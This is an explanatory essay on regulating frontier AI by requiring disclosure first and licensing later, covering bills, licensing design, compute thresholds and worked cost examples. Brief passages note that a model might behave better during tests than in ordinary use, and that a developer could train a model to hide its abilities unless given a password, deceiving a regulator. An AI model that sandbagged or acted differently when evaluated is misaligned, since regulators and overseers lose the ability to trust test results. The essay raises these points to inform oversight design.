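# Disclosure First, Licensing Later: Transparency Rules as a Step Toward Licensing Frontier AI

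## What does it mean to put disclosure before licensing?

Transparency-first sequencing is a proposal for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Its supporters want legislatures to start by requiring developers to publish or report how they test their models, what dangers they find and how they limit those dangers. Lawmakers might later introduce licensing, which would bar developers from training or releasing a model until a public authority had approved it. They would use what the disclosures revealed to design the licensing rules.

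The case for requiring disclosure before licensing starts from how little outsiders know. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that policymakers knew about generative models only what the companies had chosen to tell them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, showed that information was still scarce, citing a 2024 index of openness on which major developers averaged 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects after release. To license models with so little information, a government would have to decide which models need a licence and which tests they must pass, and it would need staff able to judge the results. Supporters of disclosure first think it can supply much of what licensing requires. Critics expect a disclosure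 law meant as a first step to stay in place with nothing stronger after it.

### The range of rules

A government has several options between leaving an industry alone and licensing it. They differ mainly in who checks a firm's claims and whether anyone can stop the product.

A disclosure duty is milder than an audit requirement, premarket notification or licensing. It requires a firm to publish or report information but gives the government no power over the product itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of American securities law, which since 1934 has required companies to file annual and quarterly financial reports. An audit requirement adds an examiner from outside the firm. Bommasani and colleagues note that in 2025 legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills requiring frontier developers to publish safety protocols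 and undergo annual audits. Premarket notification goes further, because the firm must notify an agency before it sells a product and may proceed only if the agency does not object in time. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose something close to this for AI, a national registry to which developers would report qualifying models before public deployment.

With government standards, the state itself decides what is safe enough. American law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and California's building code limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches. A power to block lets an authority keep a product off the market, or remove it, after finding a serious violation, but firms in good standing need no permission. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its stock. Under licensing, a product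 stays off the market until the authority approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as its models.

Licensing is also called approval regulation. Under the definition in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, did not qualify because it required developers to report certain test results to the government, but no permission depended on the results. A permit that required no testing would not qualify either.

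The two halves also strengthen each other. A firm that needs approval has to run its tests the way the regulator wants. It will usually test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's bar for release is likely to be higher than its own. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. A disclosure duty creates none of these pressures directly, since a company that reports a bad result may still release the model.

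Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles drug approval, from a licence to develop one at all. Development licences are rarer, but precedents include special certificates for experimental aircraft and American controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The argument for requiring them in AI is that someone can steal or leak a model before its release, and that developers use models internally well before the public sees them.

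Actual proposals do not always fit one category. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues analyse disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing separately, but find that the boundaries between such categories are malleable. Under the registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, for example, developers would confidentially disclose each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The agency running the registry could also take a model off the market, because it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and a developer who filed deceptive information could lose its registration.

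### How the proposal took shape

In May 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for licences for advanced models. Senators and witnesses at Altman's Senate hearing suggested several remedies, including licensing and mandatory testing, but Meehan (2023) observed in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* that only transparency seemed to appeal to everyone.

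Two months later Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft proposed three building blocks for regulation: processes for writing safety standards, ways to give regulators visibility into what developers do, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Visibility included disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Licensing was one of the compliance mechanisms, but they considered it warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that premature rules could entrench a poor understanding of the technology, and that a regulator short of expertise could fall under the industry's influence. They gave no timetable, but their conditions imply that licensing would come after other measures.

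Hadfield, one of the 24, explicitly proposed that order the same month with Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Registration would come first and build a core of public expertise. If policymakers then saw a need for licensing, the registry would be its foundation, though Hadfield and colleagues allowed that disclosure and auditing might be enough. By contrast, in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate hearing, a sponsor of the framework associated with Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley describes a single package with a licensing regime, transparency requirements and an independent oversight body.

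The first big legislative fight was over California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing to train. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill had two main parts. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They would also have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, which the state attorney general could have enforced by suing for damages. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have needed to be able to shut down the models they control. The bill went well beyond disclosure, but no model would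 have needed prior approval. The commentator Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarised most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller models proved just as dangerous. He insisted that any California rule rest on "empirical evidence and science", and that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Meeting both demands requires a way to gather evidence quickly, and a disclosure law is an obvious candidate.

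Seventeen days later Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published one, though they still disagreed about SB 1047. Their joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), asked that developers notify the public when they first observe a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and publish safety cases (arguments that their models will not cause a catastrophe), which would not need a regulator's approval. It also asked for whistleblower protection. Ball and Kokotajlo recommended transparency partly because it had less downside than other rules and was more likely to win wide support.

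Newsom had meanwhile asked three academic and policy leaders, including Cuéllar, for advice. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report in June 2025. They took no side on any bill, but recommended what they called evidence-generating policy: public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They argued that knowing what developers do about safety helps a government judge whether it must intervene further. They called transparency an "instrumental, rather than terminal" goal and said it is often insufficient without independent verification. They also warned that the opportunity to legislate might not last.

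Anthropic, a leading developer, made a similar case in July 2025. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed that the largest developers publish a summary of each model's test results and a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. It described disclosure as "a practical first step" that could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation was warranted, and it called rigid government standards counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. (Anthropic changed its position in June 2026.) California enacted its own disclosure law, SB 53, later in 2025.

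### The worry about stopping there

Newsom feared that a law covering too few models would create a false sense of security. A year earlier, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, had used the same phrase about laws that require too little. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a Senate subcommittee that transparency rules, audits and ethical principles are necessary but are "half-measures" that risk giving the impression that "lawmakers have done enough". He said industry has routinely turned such procedural duties into box-checking. On this view, a disclosure law relieves the political pressure that might have produced a stronger law, while companies go on releasing what they like and nothing obliges a later legislature to revisit the subject.

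The history of tobacco regulation gives the worry some support. American law required a one-line warning on cigarette packs from 1966, and Bommasani and colleagues recount how weak federal regulation then displaced stronger efforts by the states. Carpenter and Ezell raise a separate problem with timing. They think lessons from light rules can improve stricter ones, but they concede that recovery may be hard if the worst risks materialise during the learning period.

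### Who supports disclosure now

In the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, a co-author of the 2023 paper urged governments to establish visibility immediately and gave the personal view that some form of licensing will likely be needed. The post treats licensing as the part that needs more thought, because licences can entrench the leading companies.

Others want to decide later whether to require licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is arguably to help society reduce its uncertainty about the risks, and they leave open how strict later requirements should be. Hadfield and her co-authors also belong to this group, as does Anthropic's 2025 framework. This group would count a finding that licensing is unnecessary as a success of the policy.

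A third group wants nothing beyond disclosure. In the academic debate, the libertarian writers whom Carpenter and Ezell describe come closest to this position. They oppose licensing and would rely on self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits after harm occurs. Not all of these writers favour mandatory disclosure. But a legislator or company that shares their view of licensing may still accept a disclosure law because it imposes little burden or because it might prevent stricter regulation.

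All these people can vote for the same bill, but they are likely to disagree about whether an agency should get the staff and powers to examine what companies file, whether the law should set a date for review, and whether a federal version should bar states from going further.

Much of their dispute depends on two questions of fact. One is whether disclosure produces what licensing needs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which deals with tests of AI capability, calls transparency a weak instrument of governance but a necessary precondition for stronger ones. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) says that the required disclosures about training data fall short of their own aims and that the means of checking their accuracy are lacking. Graham warns in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that, in long experience outside AI, even simple disclosure measures that reduce public risks have proved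 very hard to build.

The other question is whether governments act on what they learn. American drug law moved from inspecting drugs after sale to reviewing them before sale, but Carpenter and Ezell, who recount that history, find no systematic evidence that regulation tends to move in one direction. AI regulation itself provided little evidence at first. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' risk management, let alone the risks themselves.

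## What would a licensing agency need to know, and can disclosure supply it?

A licensing agency needs a clear definition of the product, a valid test, a pass mark, capable staff and a way to catch false or missing data. Disclosure helps most with the definition and least with catching false data.

### How an approval scheme might work

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a licensing process for frontier AI in detail, modelled mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would report the plan to a federal agency, then need permission to begin. Its application would describe the model's design, training data and security, and predict how capable the model would be at set points during training. While training ran, the agency and the developer would agree on the conditions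 for release and on an experiment to test each condition. The developer would run the experiments, the agency would check them, and a successful model would get a certificate stating where and how the developer could deploy it. Inspections and incident reports would follow.

The same work grades twelve practical obstacles and calls five of them "deep", meaning that licensing will not work without much more research: writing a complete list of conditions, showing that a model meets them, stopping secret deployment, keeping the computing threshold up to date, and avoiding delays that would make the United States lose its lead. It still favours licensing because it judges disclosure and registration too weak for the risks.

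Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They argue that drug approval works because of conditions that drug regulators can take for granted. A drug is a definite molecule. The regulator can keep track of the small number of firms, and it sees trials on roughly the same schedule as they do. Doctors, insurers and drug enforcement agencies make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug on any scale. Above all, researchers know where to look for harm. They have measured liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate its probability.

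Frontier AI fits this picture poorly. Carpenter and Ezell think the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Drug regulators mostly estimate the odds of known harms, but AI regulators may be unable to do this for the harms they can name, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

"Disclosure First, Licensing Later" suggests that many of the conditions that make licensing difficult could change. Registration and reporting rules raise several of the same problems as licensing, such as defining the covered systems and spotting firms that do not comply, so officials can learn from handling them under a light rule before they enforce a strict one. Regulation also changes firms. Banks and drug companies keep compliance departments because their regulators expect it, and those departments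 produce records that an outsider can follow. Rising training costs may also leave only a few developers at the frontier, with data centres too large to hide easily.

### Deciding what counts as one model

Unlike a drug, an AI model changes after release, sometimes a lot. Developers and customers can train it further or connect it to software tools, and either step may give it abilities it did not have when it was tested. This makes it hard to say when a firm needs a new licence. It also makes evidence harder to pool, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, because thousands of reports about a model may concern many different versions, whereas the experiences of thousands of patients can be combined because they all took the same compound.

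Guha and colleagues raise the same difficulty about updates, because updates often fix faults and a slow approval process would delay them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had licensed more than 500 AI medical devices by October 2022, and it has explored approving certain future changes to devices in advance. This advance approval would not cover using a device in a new setting or for a new group of patients.

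Disclosure could help an agency decide when a changed model needs a new licence. Each developer would register its models under fixed names, report every substantial change, and give test results from before and after. Within a few years the agency could see which changes tend to alter the results and require a new licence only for those. Guha and colleagues see a similar use for registration in tracking incidents, since a regulator can do little with a report of harm if it cannot tell which system caused it.

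But the records would miss changes made by companies that build products on another firm's model, and by people who modify a model with openly released weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), unless the law also required them to report. Carpenter and Ezell add that these companies often lack the access and expertise to test as thoroughly as the original developer.

Because a model could be stolen before release, licensing may also need to cover earlier stages. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. Under such a system, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need licences for the training run and the release. An agency would learn very little about the first two stages from a disclosure duty that begins at release.

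### Finding a test that measures the danger

Crash tests can imitate real crashes because car makers know roughly how cars crash. Guha and colleagues contrast this with general-purpose models, whose makers do not know all the ways customers will use them. Smith wrote in January 2024 that even leading developers were discovering safety problems and new abilities after release.

Much safety testing consists of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators apply to financial institutions. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 crisis but did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers are likewise limited to the scenarios they can imagine. A model's training might also lead it to behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

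A disclosure law can improve tests if it makes developers publish their testing methods along with their scores. Other researchers can then try to reproduce the results. Later, the agency can compare the tests' predictions with the incidents that users report, and drop the tests that predicted badly. Carpenter and Ezell hope for something like this, though they expect it to take considerable time and money, judging by the decades regulators have spent on systems for reporting drug side effects.

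The usefulness of disclosure depends on what the law requires developers to report. Guha and colleagues think reports on how a model performs are more useful than reports on how it was built, because researchers still have a poor understanding of how the second affects the first. For example, Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific texts, but it produced false statements much as models trained on the open web do.

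Guha and colleagues identify several feasibility problems with disclosure, the first of which is that some of the information does not exist. A law can require a developer to list a system's likely effects on society, but the developer may have no reliable way to foresee them. It can require an explanation of why a model gave a particular answer, but researchers have not agreed on how to find out. Incident reports are also less useful for catastrophic risks. They can show whether a test predicts fraud, because fraud is common, but they could show whether a test predicts engineered pandemics only if such pandemics occurred.

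Letting developers pick their own tests weakens the evidence further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of looking safe on any single test. A developer that runs five independent tests has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting at least one reassuring result. If the law lets it choose which results to report, it can publish only that one without saying anything false. Clinical researchers have dealt with a similar problem by registering trials, and Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could require AI developers to register their tests, datasets and measures before release. Developers would need to register each test before running it, so that they could not drop an unwelcome result without leaving a visible gap.

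### Setting the pass mark

For commercial space launches, the FAA limits expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast to 0.0001. *Certified Safe* sees no prospect of such a precise figure for frontier AI soon. One alternative it mentions is a looser standard, under which developers would have to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable and the remaining risk could not be plainly unacceptable.

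Aircraft certification also depends on thousands of specific conditions. One requires that a flight attendant have an emergency way into the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated, a possibility someone had to think of before writing the rule. An AI licensing agency could collect the dangers and safeguards that developers describe in their reports and turn the best of them into a common list. The agency would then not have to start from scratch, and it would see which safeguards firms can already afford.

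A record of what firms do does not establish how much risk the public should accept. If developers' safeguards fail one time in ten on average, a firm whose safeguards fail one time in twelve is better than average but may still be much too dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst harm on record is the worst that can happen, which an agency would be doing if it based its licensing conditions only on reported incidents.

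*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way to begin before regulators have settled what counts as passing. It recommends that policymakers first require developers to follow broad principles, such as that frontier systems be safe and secure, and replace these with specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper assumes that a regulator can judge whether a firm's practices are adequate before it can write detailed rules. This approach resembles transparency-first sequencing but is more demanding at the start, since developers must meet the principles and regulators and outside bodies must watch closely how they do it. The paper also calls on governments to build up their regulatory capacity urgently, without waiting for the rules to mature.

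### Drawing the threshold

A licensing law must define which models it covers. Guha and colleagues noted in 2023 that a single website hosted more than 120,000 models, and licensing even a small share of those could overwhelm a regulator.

Most proposals set their threshold by computing power, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047 used 10^26. Computing power is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it against a data centre's records, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

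However, developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years, and about 1.6 × 10^24 in four. Hardware is also getting cheaper. The paper reports a projection that matching a model that cost over $150 million to train in 2024 could cost $1 million by 2028. An agency would then want to lower its threshold to keep covering dangerous models, but also to raise it to avoid regulating everyone who has a few advanced chips.

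Thresholds in revenue or research spending, such as those Anthropic proposed in 2025, apply to the company instead of the model. An official can check them against a firm's accounts, and they do not become outdated whenever algorithms improve. They also exempt small firms. However, a company may develop a dangerous model before it has much revenue. Guha and colleagues make a similar point about a Senate bill that would have licensed only companies with many users and large sales, noting that OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. A spending threshold can cover a company that has investors but no customers yet, but neither threshold covers a small laboratory with a cheap and dangerous model.

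An invented example shows how reported test results could help an agency choose. Ten developers report how many operations they used in training and how their model scored, out of 100, on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. Suppose for now that the test is sound and that any score above 60 is dangerous.

| Invented model | Training operations | Test score | Over 10^26? | Dangerous? |
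|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10^26 | 81 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | 74 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 22 | Yes | No |
| D | 1.5 × 10^26 | 66 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 8 × 10^25 | 48 | No | No |
| F | 5 × 10^25 | 41 | No | No |
| G | 3 × 10^25 | 35 | No | No |
| H | 9 × 10^24 | 69 | No | Yes |
| I | 6 × 10^24 | 18 | No | No |
| J | 2 × 10^24 | 12 | No | No |

A threshold of 10^26 covers three of the four dangerous models. It also covers C, a large but harmless model, and misses H, a small model whose developer trained it heavily on biology papers. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds E, F and G, all harmless, and still misses H. The agency would have to cover eight models, half of them harmless, to include H. With these reports, it could keep 10^26 as the general rule and add a second rule for smaller models trained on sensitive biological data.

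It could do this only because H's developer had to report. If the disclosure law had applied only from 10^26 upwards, the agency would have seen only A, B, C and D. The only visible error would have been the inclusion of C, which was harmless, and officials might reasonably have concluded that their threshold was too strict. A disclosure law meant to inform a later licensing threshold therefore has to cover models well below the threshold lawmakers expect to set, at least with a short form or a sample of smaller models.

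The example also relies on the scores being accurate. Suppose C's developer tested the model without web access, and that with access it would have scored 64. C is then dangerous too, and the threshold classified it correctly.

### Catching false and missing data

Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. It gave regulators technical-sounding explanations for the discrepancies until August 2015, when an employee ignored instructions from supervisors and told regulators the truth. *Certified Safe* uses the case to show how AI developers might deceive a regulator. A developer could make a model look weak in testing by training it to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. The developer could also win approval for one model and deploy another.

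Disclosure helps an agency check a firm's claims mainly by putting them on record, where employees, rivals and researchers can contradict them. A prosecutor can also charge the firm with lying if the law makes that an offence. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register, so registration may also make firms more careful. But none of these effects enables an official to tell a true report from a plausible false one.

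Other industries show how poorly reporting can work when nobody checks. In 1994, after federal agencies had cut back their sampling of food products, Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 food labels would depend largely on the food industry. Guha and colleagues also report that almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules of the federal clinical trials registry, and that officials were reluctant to punish anyone even though the law allowed daily penalties of thousands of dollars. Licensing alone does not solve this problem. According to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite, drug companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research five years after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008.

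Outside auditors could check developers' reports, but someone has to make sure the auditors are independent and accurate. Guha and colleagues call both tasks notoriously difficult, and they found no American agency with the position or resources to do the audits itself.

Missing reports may be a bigger problem than false ones. Carpenter and Ezell describe several situations in which a regulator must decide with incomplete information. It may know the developer but not see all its tests, or know the original model but not a modified version. It may see every test and still miss a danger that the tests do not detect. Or it may never learn that the developer exists. A well-drafted disclosure law can help with unreported tests and modified models, but not with inadequate tests or developers that hide from the government.

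Internal use falls into the same gap. A firm could copy a model as soon as training ends and have its own engineers use it long before release. *Certified Safe* rates secret deployment of this kind among the deep obstacles, since firms will be more tempted to do it as models become more valuable. If the duty to report starts at release, an agency's records will omit everything that happened earlier, including accidents, and the models will look safer than they were. Lawmakers can narrow the gap by requiring a report when a firm first uses a model internally. *Certified Safe* also recommends protecting whistleblowers and better tracking large-scale computing, so that officials do not have to rely on the developer to learn of a training run.

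### Whether an agency learns by reading reports

Hadfield and her co-authors expected a registry to build a core of public expertise. Reports would teach officials which tests exist, what results are normal, and which companies answer questions fully. A legal duty to receive them also gives an agency a reason to hire people who can read them.

Yet running a disclosure law can teach an agency little about judging models, because the job doesn't require that skill. Guha and colleagues find disclosure attractive partly because it is "forgiving of regulatory inexpertise", since a regulator can demand all "material" information and leave the developer to decide what that means. Useful disclosure takes more work, because officials must know what to ask for and check the answers.

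The US government struggled to disclose its own use of AI, even though its agencies had no trade secrets to protect from competitors. A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish lists of their AI systems. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and the border agency did not count its facial recognition as AI. An earlier attempt to compile such a list took about 30 Stanford students more than a year.

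Judging a frontier model takes practice with the model itself. Someone who only reads reports can notice that two figures disagree, but it takes testing to find results that the developer did not get or did not look for. In *Certified Safe*, the agency would repeat a random or secret sample of the developer's experiments and gradually build a private collection of its own experiments that developers could not prepare for. Smith thinks a licensing body would eventually need in-house specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering, and enough money and computing power to run experiments. He considers speed the most important requirement. The FDA's median review of a standard drug took about ten months in 2018, which is a long time in a field where, according to *Certified Safe*, no developer's lead lasts more than a year.

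Existing regulators give some idea of how large a licensing agency might need to be. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion. Of that, $4.6 billion was for the safety of medical products, and slightly more than half of this amount came from industry fees. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. *Certified Safe* argues that an AI regulator could be far smaller than the FDA because only a handful of models would be under review at any time. That is plausible for new models, but the workload would grow quickly if each substantial update needed a new review.

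Hiring may be harder than finding the money. In the 2022 figures that Guha and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service. *Certified Safe* suggests borrowing academics for particular reviews and leaving routine tests to trusted developers, so that only the people making the decisions need rare skills. Leaving tests to developers would reduce the staff needed, but the agency would lose some of the independence it exists to provide.

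Governments have begun to build hands-on expertise without licensing anyone. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States, Japan and Canada followed with their own. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made research on testing its first goal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A government that wants disclosure to prepare it for licensing needs both testing and reporting, and the people who test the models should also read the reports. It has to provide the staff, computers and access to models separately, because rules that require developers to publish information do not supply them.

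The agency may be able to learn some things only after licensing begins, because the need for approval is what makes firms test the way a regulator wants. *Certified Safe* recommends that lawmakers consider approval requirements under any regulatory scheme, partly because they encourage openness. This is a reason not to delay licensing until disclosure has answered every question. *Certified Safe* allows for the agency to start by approving only releases and take on training later.

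## When is it worth waiting for evidence?

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology early know little about its effects, but if they wait until the effects are plain, so many people may depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses it to explain why Anthropic, the company he runs, at first backed only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Amodei saw a high risk that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the worst dangers.

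The argument for waiting rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A traveller who might have to cancel will pay extra for a refundable ticket. Similarly, a government that postpones licensing can still introduce it later, and it avoids the cost of licensing if the danger turns out to be small. But licensing can also keep choices open, because an agency that holds back a model can allow its release later, while nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it. Whether to wait therefore depends largely on whether the harm or the law would be harder to undo.

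### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that licensing costs society 10 in each of two periods, including the benefits lost through delay, and prevents all harm. The risk has a 0.2 probability of being real. If it is real, the harm is 60 in each period without licensing. Disclosure costs nothing.

Licensing now costs 10 + 10 = 20. Never licensing costs 0.2 × (60 + 60) = 24 on average.

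With disclosure first, the government does not require licenses in the first period, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the risk is real, x is the chance that disclosure reveals it and the government then requires licenses. A real risk costs 10 in the second period if this happens and 60 otherwise. The total expected cost is 12 + 0.2 × [10x + 60(1 − x)] = 24 − 10x, which is below the cost of licensing now, 20, only if x is above 0.4.

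| Policy | Cost if first-period harm is 60 | Cost if first-period harm is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| License now | 20 | 20 |
| Never license | 24 | 36 |
| Disclosure first, x = 0.2 | 22 | 34 |
| Disclosure first, x = 0.4 | 20 | 32 |
| Disclosure first, x = 0.8 | 16 | 28 |
| Disclosure first, x = 1 | 14 | 26 |

In the right-hand column, a real risk does twice as much damage in the first period. The loss from waiting is then 36 − 10x, which is more than 20 at every x, so even perfect disclosure followed by guaranteed action comes too late.

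x can be lower than it looks because it is the product of two probabilities. If disclosure would reveal a real danger 60% of the time, and the government would act on 60% of those findings, x is only 0.36 and licensing now is the better choice.

The probability of the risk matters just as much. At a probability of 0.25, waiting is better only if x exceeds 0.8. At 0.3, waiting is worse whatever x is. Below one in six, licensing now is worse than never licensing. Two people who agree on every other number could still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the probability at 0.15 and the other at 0.3.

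The example leaves out several things that could change the answer. If disclosure leads the government to license a harmless technology a quarter of the time, waiting costs 2 more and x has to exceed 0.6. If licences stop only half the harm, licensing now costs 32, which is more than doing nothing.

The example also assumes that an early licence stays in force for both periods, even if the risk turns out not to exist. If the government instead learned after the first period whether the risk existed, and could repeal an unnecessary licence at once, licensing first would cost 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, while waiting with equally good information would cost 14. So the case for waiting depends heavily on licences being hard to repeal.

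### Learning by waiting or learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) presents a fuller model of the same problem. In it, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being stuck with the technology, and the damage it would then do.

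The estimated chance of a disaster falls with every year that passes without one. In the main example, it starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimate falls to about 8%. The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

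If the new technology improves faster, raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters relatively little. When damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt faster.

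In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. This is nearly the opposite of disclosure first, since the restrictions come early and the government relaxes them as it learns.

However, their model assumes that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology, so restrictions do not slow learning. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) instead assumes that regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals problems sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of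 the study, gives the replacement of workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess before AI is on the market. The argument for faster adoption is much weaker if a rollout cannot be reversed.

Neither assumption holds for every danger from frontier AI. A developer that discovers fraud can often respond by changing the model or closing accounts, but evidence about engineered pandemics has to come from tests before release. A disclosure law can make developers publish those tests, but a licensing agency could demand them too. Waiting therefore has the most option value for common, reversible harms, while most proposals for licensing frontier AI are meant to prevent other kinds.

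Years without a disaster may also be less reassuring than Acemoglu and Lensman's model implies. In their model, the technology either has disastrous uses or does not, so each safe year is evidence that it does not. But frontier developers keep releasing AI systems with new abilities, so a good record for last year's systems is weaker evidence about this year's.

### Preparing while holding back

Governments can prepare to regulate AI while they wait for evidence. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that they avoid overregulating AI in the short term while spending heavily on the ability to regulate it later. The proposal assumes that within ten years AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that building the institutions for it will take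 years.

"Disclosure First, Licensing Later" proposes requiring developers to publish non-sensitive safety information and report the rest confidentially to the government, with audits to follow. It also calls for whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft and higher pay for government experts. Most of this would require little of developers. According to the paper, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have had about five companies each send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear the main cost, and the paper argues that almost any realistic amount is worth spending, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would justify it.

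All this raises x in the worked example. An agency with its own testers is more likely to spot a danger, and one with trained staff and legal powers can act on it sooner. For now, Winter and Bullock oppose a licensing system modelled on drug approval, partly because they think governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-run risk, since research would continue in authoritarian states. If they are right, licences would give only partial protection.

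The weak point of waiting for evidence is deciding when to stop. Winter and Bullock want governments to be able to respond "if it ever becomes clear that regulation is needed", but people who disagree about AI today may also disagree about whether that has become clear. Winter and Bullock suggest one partial remedy, which is to pass rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. A legislature would have to agree on the condition in advance.

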